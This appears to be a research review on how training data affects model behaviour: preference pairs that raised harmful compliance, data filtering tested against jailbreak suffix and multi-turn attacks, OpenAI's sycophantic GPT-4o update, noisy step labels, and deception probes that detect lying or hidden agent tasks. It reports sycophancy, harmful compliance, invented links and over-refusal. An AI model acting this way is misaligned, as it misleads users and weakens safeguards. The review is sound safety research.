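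They then computed the same kind of difference for every training pair, subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one. Each pair's score is the cosine similarity between its difference and the probe. The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A high score suggests that training on the pair pushes the model towards the behaviour that appeared during DPO. As a check, the researchers added the probe to the earlier version's activations. This made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a constraint.

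In the five highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. One of these prompts asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The five lowest-scoring pairs had the opposite pattern. In one, the chosen response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The model was therefore trained toward both compliance and refusal, and it learned to comply when requests had constraints.

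### Checking the 78% and 84% reductions

The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the earlier version each time.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% | The same, plus a slightly lower maths score |
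| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No drop in maths score |

The percentages are relative to a model retrained on the unaltered data. If that model complied with half of the 120 requests, a 78% reduction would mean that the model trained on the altered data complied with 11% of them. Goodfire's main text reports that removing pairs did not hurt performance on a test of over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, but its appendix reports that both removing and swapping slightly increased over-refusal.

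The 84% figure needs more caution because it is the best of several attempts. Goodfire used four methods to identify the worst source models, and each picked a different set of four. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that scores a pair by its closest match among the 150 examples instead of by its similarity to their average. Dropping four sources also removes far more data. If all 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include a response from at least one of the four.

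The first experiment comes close to showing a decline in the strict sense. The full data set contains the filtered one, and training on the extra 30,000 pairs made the model more harmful on these requests. But the researchers selected those pairs because they seemed likely to have this effect. Adding 30,000 typical pairs might not have made the model more harmful.

### Were the pairs mislabelled?

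Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that the data contain systematically mislabelled pairs. But swapping could have worked even if the original labels were right, because it turns thousands of examples that favour compliance into examples that favour refusal. Deciding which labels were wrong would require trusted labels and a stated policy. For instance, many people would accept a rude poem about a politician, and by their standard the original label was right.

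Other pairs are harder to defend. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one from Dolci, the preference data for the newer OLMo 3 models. The prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer who can supply a substance in discreet packaging. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses.

The grading method could produce such labels repeatedly. If GPT-4o's rubric for OLMo 2 rewarded helpfulness and following instructions, as the UltraFeedback ratings do, a refusal would tend to score lower than a competent harmful answer. A refusal also fails to deliver the 50-word message the user asked for, which might explain why constraints mattered so much. However, when the researchers had an AI judge rank the pairs by toxicity, adding an instruction-following score did not make the ranking significantly more useful, which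 counts against this explanation.

Preference data collected for safety can be just as ambiguous. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the chosen response in PKU-SafeRLHF is the safer of two but may still be dangerous, while "rejected" in HH-RLHF can mean less helpful. In one HH-RLHF pair, the rejected response declines to provide a senator's home address. GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen response unsafe in 82.2% of the pairs from one of the two data sets. Of 92,840 pairs in total, only 10,931 had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Many of the other labels may be correct by the annotators' own standard, but they mislead a developer who assumes that "chosen" means "safe". A model trained with DPO can still learn something useful from a pair in which a bad answer beat a worse one.

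### The same loss in larger models

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's larger follow-up, reports a similar loss in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three were trained on Dolci, an open data set of about 260,000 preference pairs, and the largest was trained on another, Tulu 3. After DPO, the models scored higher on general tests but refused fewer harmful requests, and fewer harmless ones too. The data seem to have made the models more compliant in general, which is partly what the developers wanted.

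Bhalla and colleagues also tried to predict, before training, what a model would learn. They used a tool that breaks a model's activations into recognisable concepts, and measured which concepts were more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones. These differences closely matched the changes in the model's responses after DPO (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). We would expect this result if DPO teaches a model any recurring difference between chosen and rejected responses, intended or not.

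For example, the analysis flagged pairs about sensitive topics in which the chosen responses contained more links. After DPO, a Llama model added many more links to its answers on such topics, and almost all of them were invented. The researchers reduced this behaviour but could not eliminate it. Ai2 (2026), which built Dolci, says Goodfire traced only part of the rise in harmful compliance to pairs whose chosen response complied with a harmful request.

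Refusal may be unusually easy to trace to particular training examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee looked for the source of seven behaviours that an OLMo 3 model showed after supervised fine-tuning on a small sample of its usual data. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible. For most behaviours this worked no better than removing examples at random, and refusal was the main exception. The model told users that their feelings were valid just as often after they removed 10% of the data, although fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such wording. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already picked up most of these habits in earlier training, and that fine-tuning on almost any chatbot data brings them out.

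### Harm without a wrong label

Training examples can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody would call them errors. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied the Tulu 3 supervised fine-tuning data, which contain 939,343 prompts with example responses. These data have no chosen and rejected labels, so annotators could not have mislabelled any preferences.

The researchers compared examples by their gradients, which describe how training on each example would change the model's weights. They computed gradients for all the Tulu 3 examples and for 43,469 unsafe responses from another data set, then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to the unsafe ones. For comparison, they removed 20% at random, or the 20% that an AI judge rated least safe.

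They tested the resulting models with an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is more likely to comply. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random removal | AI judge | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
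| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient method did best on every model, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. A second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation, also succeeded least often with this method. On Qwen, the attack's success rate fell from 43.0% to 36.3%.

Comparing the methods only at 20% removal somewhat understates the AI judge's performance, which was best on Llama 3.2 at 10%. Attack success then fell to 35.0%, close to the gradient method's 33.7% at 10%. The judge's filter stopped helping beyond 10%, while the gradient filter was still improving at 20%. Removing 40% with the gradient filter brought attack success back up to 39.0%, slightly above the result with all the data, so the larger cut probably removed examples that supported safety.

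Most of the removed examples that Reddy and colleagues describe look harmless. In one mathematics collection, program crashes were more common in the removed examples than in those kept. Elsewhere, the filter tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function. It even removed a plain refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography, which is surely the right response. The researchers suggest that direct, immediately helpful answers may teach a general habit of compliance, but they call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that the features cause the damage.

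These results show that a preference pair can increase harmful behaviour even when its label is correct, which makes the OLMo 2 experiments harder to interpret.

### Pairs from several models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how the source of the responses affects safety. The "more" in the title refers to the number of models writing the responses, while the 10,000 prompts and the number of pairs stayed the same. They used DPO to train six language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested each on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as a successful attack.

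| Source of the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| Responses from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-4o's response chosen, the model's own rejected | 56% | 52% | 66% |

The GPT-4o pairs did surprisingly badly, given that GPT-4o is the stronger model. The source of the pairs mattered much less for general ability. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 10,000 general prompts, each model's average score on five standard tests varied by no more than two points.

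Wang and colleagues suspect that the models met the training objective by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning why one response is safer. A simple linear classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell close to zero within a few steps. Across all the data sources, attack success was lowest when the classifier separated chosen from rejected responses only moderately well.

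Nobody has identified the cue. Attack success was 51% for a similar set of pairs, which combined responses that people chose with rejected ones from the model itself. Matching the average lengths lowered it only to 49%. Cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%, and matching the responses for relevance gave 53%.

The comparison between GPT-4o pairs and self-generated pairs is also confounded, because the pairs differ in both where the responses came from and how they were labelled. A reward model ranked the self-generated responses, whereas a fixed rule always marked GPT-4o's response as chosen. Comparing self-generated pairs with pairs from the pool of 11 models is fairer, because a reward model ranked both. Attack success was higher with the pool for all six models, but the gap was three points or less for three of them, which could easily be chance with only 100 requests.

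A second measure, based on keywords in the answers, gave a different result, with the pool at least as safe as self-generated data for every model. Keyword checks are crude, because an answer can be harmless without containing a standard refusal. Still, the disagreement makes the ranking of these two sources less certain than the finding that the GPT-4o pairs did worse than self-generated data, which held by both measures on all but one model.

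Even that failure isn't evidence that the labels were wrong, since GPT-4o's response may well have been better in most pairs. The fixed rule creates a different problem, because the writer's identity always predicts the label. Adding more pairs labelled by the same rule would only reinforce this shortcut. The experiment also compares models trained on different data sources with each other, not with the same models before DPO, so it cannot show whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

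### Thumbs up for agreement

The best-known case in a commercial product involved user feedback. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it clearly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had said that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

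A thumbs-up usually accurately records what a user liked. Training that treats it as a sign of a good answer introduces a systematic error, because users may reward agreement even when the answer is wrong or harmful. More ratings of the same kind would make the preference for agreement easier to learn.

OpenAI doesn't blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In an early assessment, the company says each change had looked beneficial separately but may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In its account, OpenAI gives no results from training with and without the ratings and doesn't say how heavily they counted, so outsiders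 can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

OpenAI's tests before release partly shared the bias. The company gave the update to a small group of users and measured their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and they seemed to like the new model. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

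A dedicated test may still miss the problem if it is too broad. Bhalla and colleagues found little change in general sycophancy after DPO on Dolci, but their analysis of the data led them to look at prompts containing grand or nonsensical theories of physics, where the model had begun to praise the user.

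## Do automatically generated step labels improve with scale?

Process reward models usually improve as developers add automatically labelled solutions, but the gains soon become small, and cleaner labels have helped more than extra ones. Errors in these labels depend systematically on how hard a problem is and how good the labelling model is at solving it, so labelling more solutions in the same way repeats them. Even so, there is little evidence that adding more of these labels makes the models worse.

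### How Monte Carlo labelling goes wrong

The usual way to label steps automatically is Monte Carlo estimation, which goes back to *Math-Shepherd* (2023). A model called the completer finishes the solution several times from a given step. A hard label, the usual kind, marks the step "correct" if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. A soft label is the share of attempts that succeed.

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the problem of finding the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133, which is 205. The first row below is the paper's example, and the second is an invented counterpart.

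| Step | What the completer does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 133 = 13 × 10 (wrong) | Sees that this gives no whole-number solution, factors 133 again and reaches 205 | Correct |
| 133 = 19 × 7 (right) | Slips somewhere in every attempt | Wrong |

A weaker completer in the same example carried on from the wrong factors and failed, so it would have labelled the wrong step accurately.

Sampling more completions doesn't solve the problem, because it trades one kind of labeling error for another. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A completer that recovers from a wrong step one time in ten will therefore mark that step correct 57% of the time with eight attempts and 81% with sixteen. Extra attempts also make it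 less likely that a correct step is marked wrong because the completer failed to finish the solution.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured both kinds of error on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Four models labelled the steps and also tried each question 16 times from scratch to show how hard they found it. Most of the labels that placed the first error too early were on questions the model rarely solved. A strong maths model that placed it too late did so mostly on questions it usually solved, presumably because it could repair the mistake. The noise rate was 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

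Studies that check individual steps report higher accuracy, though it varies a lot. *Math-Shepherd* reports 86% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven completers on PRM800K, a set of human-labelled solutions to competition problems, and reports accuracies between 61.0% and 66.5%. Larger completers were not reliably more accurate. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 66.5%.

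### The Qwen team's comparison

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter maths model on each of four sets of step labels and tested the resulting models on ProcessBench. To get a high F1 score, a model must find the first error in flawed solutions and accept correct ones. ProcessBench's four groups of problems run roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Step labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
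|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels gave the best result on grade-school problems but fell far behind the judge and human labels on the two hardest groups. The human labels cover only MATH problems, yet they worked best on harder problems too.

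The two sets of 860,000 give the cleanest comparison because they contain the same solutions, relabelled in one set by the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54.4% of the correct solutions, against 95.4% for the model trained on the judge's labels. We would expect this gap if the completer often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps, because those steps would then be labelled "wrong".

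Zhang and colleagues take the rise from 28.9 to 40.1 as a sign that more Monte Carlo data still helps. But they built the larger set themselves, using newer models to write and complete the solutions, so the rise may instead reflect better labels. The shortfall against human labels reflects a difference in label quality; the score did not fall as the data grew.

### Why best-of-8 reverses the ranking

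Zhang and colleagues also used each process reward model to choose the best of eight solutions to a problem, and counted how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. The order reversed on this test, where the model trained on their Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9% over seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for the human labels.

They attribute this to models often reaching right answers through flawed steps, especially on hard problems. A strict reward model gives such a solution a low score and may choose one with a wrong answer instead, whereas a lenient model accepts it and is counted as correct. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

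Best-of-8 shares a bias with Monte Carlo labelling because both score reasoning by the final answer. This makes it a poor test of whether a model can find wrong steps, just as biased annotators are poor judges of a reward model trained on their labels.

The reversal is also small. About two thirds of the one-point lead over human labels comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. Simply taking the most common answer among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all of these reward models.

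### Adding more of the same labels

Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests a plateau, although they don't make the comparison themselves. In preliminary trials, they generated six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 questions, at least three million solutions in total, and labelled the steps by Monte Carlo estimation. The resulting model had an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 40.1 from 860,000 solutions. If they trained on all the solutions, about three and a half times as much data made almost no difference.

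Li and colleagues tested scale more directly, on problems that involve images. They started with 565,000 solutions, whose steps had labels based on 16 completions each, and trained models on random subsets. They also tried subsets chosen by a score,

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R,

where p is the share of a solution's steps labelled correct and R is the average success rate of completions from those steps. The score favours solutions that mix right and wrong steps and whose "correct" labels rest on many successful completions. The table shows F1 on human-labelled steps for two starting models.

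| Share of data | InternVL, random | InternVL, chosen | Qwen, random | Qwen, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

With random subsets, twenty times as much data raised the InternVL model's score by less than two points. The Qwen model gained twelve points, nearly all of them from the first quarter of the data. With the chosen subsets, scores fell by about half a point between 25% and 50% of the data. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the less informative solutions added at that stage, but a difference that small could also arise between two training runs.

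Training the InternVL model on only the most reliable labels, the quarter of the data with the highest R, gave a score of 62.8, slightly worse than training on a random quarter. The quarter with the lowest completion success rates gave 64.2, better than random, even though its labels were more doubtful. A model needs enough steps labeled "wrong" to learn what an error looks like, and these made up 12.6% of that quarter but only 3.6% of the full set.

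Relabeling the doubtful steps as wrong didn't help either. When Li and colleagues required two successful completions out of 16 to label a step correct, instead of one, the InternVL model's score on the full data fell from 65.1 to 64.3. Requiring three lowered it to 63.0. Zhang and colleagues also got worse results as they raised the threshold. A step with one success may be a mistake that the completer repaired or a correct step in a hard problem, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

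Ding and colleagues come closest to showing a decline in the strict sense. They report that without denoising, a model quickly overfits to the wrong labels. They trained for a single pass over the data, so each step used new examples, and any decline happened as the model saw more data. But their curve doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more training, and they don't compare it with a curve for clean labels.

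### Keeping labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the AI judge placed the first error at the same step, a procedure they call consensus filtering. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A model trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Since the remaining labels all matched the judge's, Monte Carlo estimation mainly helped to identify the 60% of judge-labelled solutions that the model didn't need.

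They then filtered three million solutions down to 1.5 million and compared hard labels with soft ones. The two did about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The researchers suspect that noise had hidden the difference. If five of eight attempts from a correct step succeed, the step gets a soft label of 0.625, which reflects the completer's ability more than whether the step is correct. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on hard labels from the filtered data, had an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge alone.

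In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to two completers. On 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong one's were 83.4% accurate. Where the two agreed, accuracy was 94.1%. It would be 94.7% if their errors were independent, so they seem to have shared few errors. That would make sense if the weak completer tends to fail even after a correct step, while the strong one tends to reach the right answer even after a wrong step.

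Their reward model, trained on about 5,000 solutions filtered this way, nearly matched one trained on 300,000 unfiltered solutions when choosing the best of eight answers (75.2% against 75.5% on one benchmark, and 46.4% for both on another). Filtering explains only part of this result. In a comparison without extra copies of the wrong steps, a model trained on 5,000 random solutions scored 73.6% on the first benchmark and one trained on 5,000 filtered solutions scored 74.8%, so most of the 300,000 solutions added little.

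Checking whether two labellers agree can't reveal errors they both make. For biological reasoning, *DC-W2S* (2026) adds a check on whether labellers judge similar steps consistently. This should catch isolated mistakes, but a shared systematic error would pass this check because it affects similar steps in the same way.

### Denoising without a stronger judge

Ding and colleagues developed SCAN to clean Monte Carlo labels without a large judge. It keeps questions that the labelling model usually solves. It also softens the labels near the point where the model detects an error, because the true error is often slightly earlier. The new label for these steps is the completion success rate divided by the model's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. If a model solves a question 80% of the time but succeeds only 20% of the time from one of these steps, the label is 0.25.

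On ProcessBench, selection and relabelling cut the noise rate from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama completer. A reward model trained on 101,000 solutions labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 56.8, and adding 97,000 from two other models raised it to 59.1. This is higher than the 56.5 from human labels, but only because of the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on automatic labels scored 45.9 and the one trained on human labels scored 50.7, while on Omni-MATH the two were level. The weaker results on these harder benchmarks may be because the first model was trained on questions the labelling model already finds easy.

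Xie and colleagues used a small judge to read each successful completion and discount those that had explicitly corrected the step being labeled. They then trained a reward model and replaced labels that differed strongly from its scores, repeating this over three rounds. On 128,000 solutions, average F1 rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the retraining. In one case, the model trained on raw labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37), while the final model gave it 35.8.

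The judge's corrections raised label accuracy by only about three points for the completer the researchers used, from 66.5% to 69.3%. F1 still rose by 14 points, which suggests that it matters which errors remain, not only how many. With the cleaned labels, F1 also kept improving with scale, rising from 57.2 to 77.9 on GSM8K and from 44.6 to 64.6 on MATH as the number of solutions grew from 16,000 to 128,000. The researchers give no matching curve for raw labels, so it isn't clear how much of this improvement depends on the cleaning.

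A retest in June 2026 found a smaller benefit from denoising. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions in several ways. The average F1 was 27.8 with plain Monte Carlo labels and 29.1 with SCAN. Much of SCAN's benefit in the original experiments may therefore have come from generating new solutions to well-chosen questions.

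Jia and colleagues did much better by discarding the step labels. Their model estimates, at each step, the probability that the solution already contains an error. Training combines these estimates into one for the whole solution, giving the highest estimates the most weight. It then compares the combined estimate with whether the final answer was wrong. This method reached 40.2, even though some right answers rest on flawed steps. The researchers chose one setting using the MATH problems in ProcessBench, but the method also beat plain Monte Carlo labels on the other three groups of problems. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had already found that adding *Math-Shepherd* step labels did not improve a model trained only on final answers.

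The step labels still have some value. In the same retest, a method called PQM scored 38.1 using Monte Carlo estimates of where the first error occurs. PQM trains the model to rank the steps of a solution instead of classifying each one separately, so part of the damage seems to come from using each noisy label to judge a single step in isolation. Both methods scored well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels with the same starting model.

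## When does more training data make a probe worse?

Two studies found that probes got worse as researchers added training examples. In both, a language model had written the added examples, and wrong labels don't obviously explain the decline. In the largest study, where filtering had left very few wrong labels, probes kept improving up to about 153,000 examples. Systematic label errors can ruin a probe, but the clearest evidence for this comes from an experiment that kept the amount of data fixed.

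### What the label should mean

Goodfire used a probe to find harmful preference pairs, but most of the probes discussed here are lie detectors, which need their own labels. Because a false statement can be an honest mistake, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, label a response as positive if the model states something it believes to be false. They count a model as believing a fact if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model states it without pressure to say otherwise, or if the model must have learned it to do well in training.

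Some labels miss this target because the text is false but the model doesn't know that. A model that gives 85 °C as the boiling point of water on Everest may just be mistaken. If researchers label such answers as lies, the labeling errors will be concentrated in hard questions, and the probe may learn to detect difficulty. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, guarded against this by keeping only examples where the model knows the right answer. Their honesty data came from MASK, a benchmark in which the model is first asked a neutral question and then pressured to answer falsely. For spam emails, they asked the model whether each one was spam and kept those where it favored the correct answer, even slightly. Some correct guesses will therefore have passed the filter.

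Role-play causes another kind of error. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that a standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues, however, want a probe to flag some role-play. They count a conspiracy theorist persona's false claims as lies if the claims contradict what the model says by default, because users see the same misinformation whether or not the model is playing a role. Both positions are reasonable, but pooling data labelled under each would mix two definitions of deception.

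Labels can also depend on whether a statement matches what the prompt led the user to expect, instead of whether it is true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built one data set around an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues would label the same statement as truthful.

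### More examples with the same shortcut

Von Klinski and colleagues tested what existing probes had learned from labels that correlate with the prompt. They had three language models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, producing 8,916 responses. In the first test, each answer kept its original prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the same persona prompt.

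In a third test, truth conflicted with obedience. For example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table shows AUROC for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, answered "yes" and "no" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
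| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, 129,776 responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe with by far the most training data did worst on the third test, scoring slightly below one built from a single pair of answers. The probes also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data size. But if the true answer is also the obedient one in every training example, more examples of that kind don't help a probe distinguish truth from obedience.

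Adding a different kind of example did help. Like the probe above it, the last probe in the table was trained on a mix of formats, but its data also included questions where the prompt told the model to answer wrongly and the label still recorded whether the answer was true. Von Klinski and colleagues designed these examples to remove the shortcuts they were testing for, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the persona test is better evidence that the examples help. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

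### Too many synthetic examples

Developers may have only a few confirmed cases of the behaviour they want to detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this problem with spam. They started with one to ten real spam emails, had GPT-4o mini write more, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam examples in this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probes also caught 10 percentage points more spam. With 10 or 20 times as many examples, performance fell again, particularly when very few of the emails were real. The procedure adds each new batch to the earlier ones, so this appears to be a decline in the strict sense, although the procedure is described only for sets up to five times the original size.

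Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes overfitted to the style of the generated text. Some of GPT-4o mini's messages were very similar to each other. All the generated messages were spam and all the ordinary emails were real, so anything typical of GPT-4o mini's writing also predicted the label. If a team starts with one real spam email and adds generated ones, half its spam examples are real after doubling, but only one in twenty after a 20-fold increase. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, since GPT-4o mini presumably wrote spam when asked for it.

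The effect of more training data depended on the type of probe. Probes that compare an email's activations with the average for each class got much worse, perhaps because repetitive messages shifted the average for spam. Linear probes levelled off. Probes that first break the activations into separate features kept improving even at 20 times the original amount.

Adding real emails could also make probes slightly worse. With 50 to 150 spam emails, training on all 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equal number of each class made no difference to AUROC on new emails. But it lowered AUROC by 0.011 on spam text messages, where the probes also caught 6 percentage points less spam at the same false alarm rate. With ten or fewer spam emails, the extra ordinary ones clearly helped, raising AUROC on new emails by 0.045.

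### A decline with both classes generated

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* reports a larger fall than the one described earlier. The probes detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction. A Llama model wrote the examples of both classes, so its general style could not reveal the label as easily as in the spam experiment. The general prompt gave the model only a definition and one example for each class. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test.

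| Training examples | General prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.568 | 0.624 |
| 30 | 0.719 | 0.702 |
| 80 | 0.778 | 0.803 |
| 170 | 0.745 | 0.837 |
| 350 | 0.741 | 0.873 |
| 590 | 0.712 | 0.879 |

With the general prompt, AUROC fell by 0.066 between 80 and 590 examples. The reported standard error of the change between neighbouring sizes is only 0.005–0.01. But every draw came from the same 600 generated examples, so the eight draws of 590 were almost identical. Another 600 examples might have given a different curve. With three other generators and the same general prompt, probes did better at 590 examples than at 80.

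The temporary peak in error that Nakkiran and colleagues studied is an unlikely explanation, because training stopped early, at the point where the probe did best on a separate set of real conversations. Some labels may be wrong, because each example was labeled by what the generator was asked to write, even if its reply didn't match the request. The extra examples may also have strengthened a pattern that doesn't hold in the test conversations.

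### When extra examples stop helping

Most of the curves in the coverage study rose and then levelled off. With detailed prompts, probes for high-stakes situations levelled off at 110–170 examples and probes for harmful replies at 110–350. Instruction probes needed at least 350, and two of the four were still improving at 590.

The study attributes this difference to how well training on one kind of conversation prepares a probe for the others. The instruction test contains six kinds, including needless refusals and answers that contradict a supplied document. When a probe was trained and tested on the same kind, the median number of examples it needed to make half its eventual improvement was 7–17 for all three concepts. But when a probe trained on one kind of real conversation was tested on the others, it scored 0.87 on high-stakes situations and only 0.59 on instruction-following.

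This gives a rough way to plan a data set. If a concept has K kinds of conversation, and a probe trained on one kind has an AUROC of T on the others, a mixed set needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of one kind. For instruction-following, K = 6 and T = 0.59 give about five, close to the measured 4.7. On real conversations, the estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets. On generated ones it managed this for only 8 of 13.

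As the number of training examples grew, probes trained on real conversations of the right kind were trending toward an AUROC of 0.99–1.00, while those trained on generated conversations were trending toward 0.84–0.96. Adding more generated examples of the same kind didn't close this gap.

### 163,016 conversations with few wrong labels

Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS, a much larger data set, from 28 sources. In most of its 163,016 conversations, the assistant says something true or false, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies. Stock replies appear under both labels, so a probe has to use the earlier messages too. The researchers also balanced true and false examples for length and number of messages.

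The dataset began with 455,899 candidates, and a filter based on AI judges removed more than half. Claude Fable 5 then checked random samples of the final data to estimate how many wrong labels remained. It disagreed with 0.74% of the labels (95% interval 0.57–0.99%), which would mean about 1,200 errors in the whole set. This method cannot find mistakes that Fable shares with the original labels.

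The researchers trained four types of probe on each of three large models and tested whether the probes could detect the steps at which an AI agent was pursuing a hidden task its user hadn't requested. Increasing the training data from 39,000 examples to the full 152,980 raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and model, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of them. Ten of the gains were 0.010 or less. The largest, 0.175, came from a combination that wasn't trained with the best available settings.

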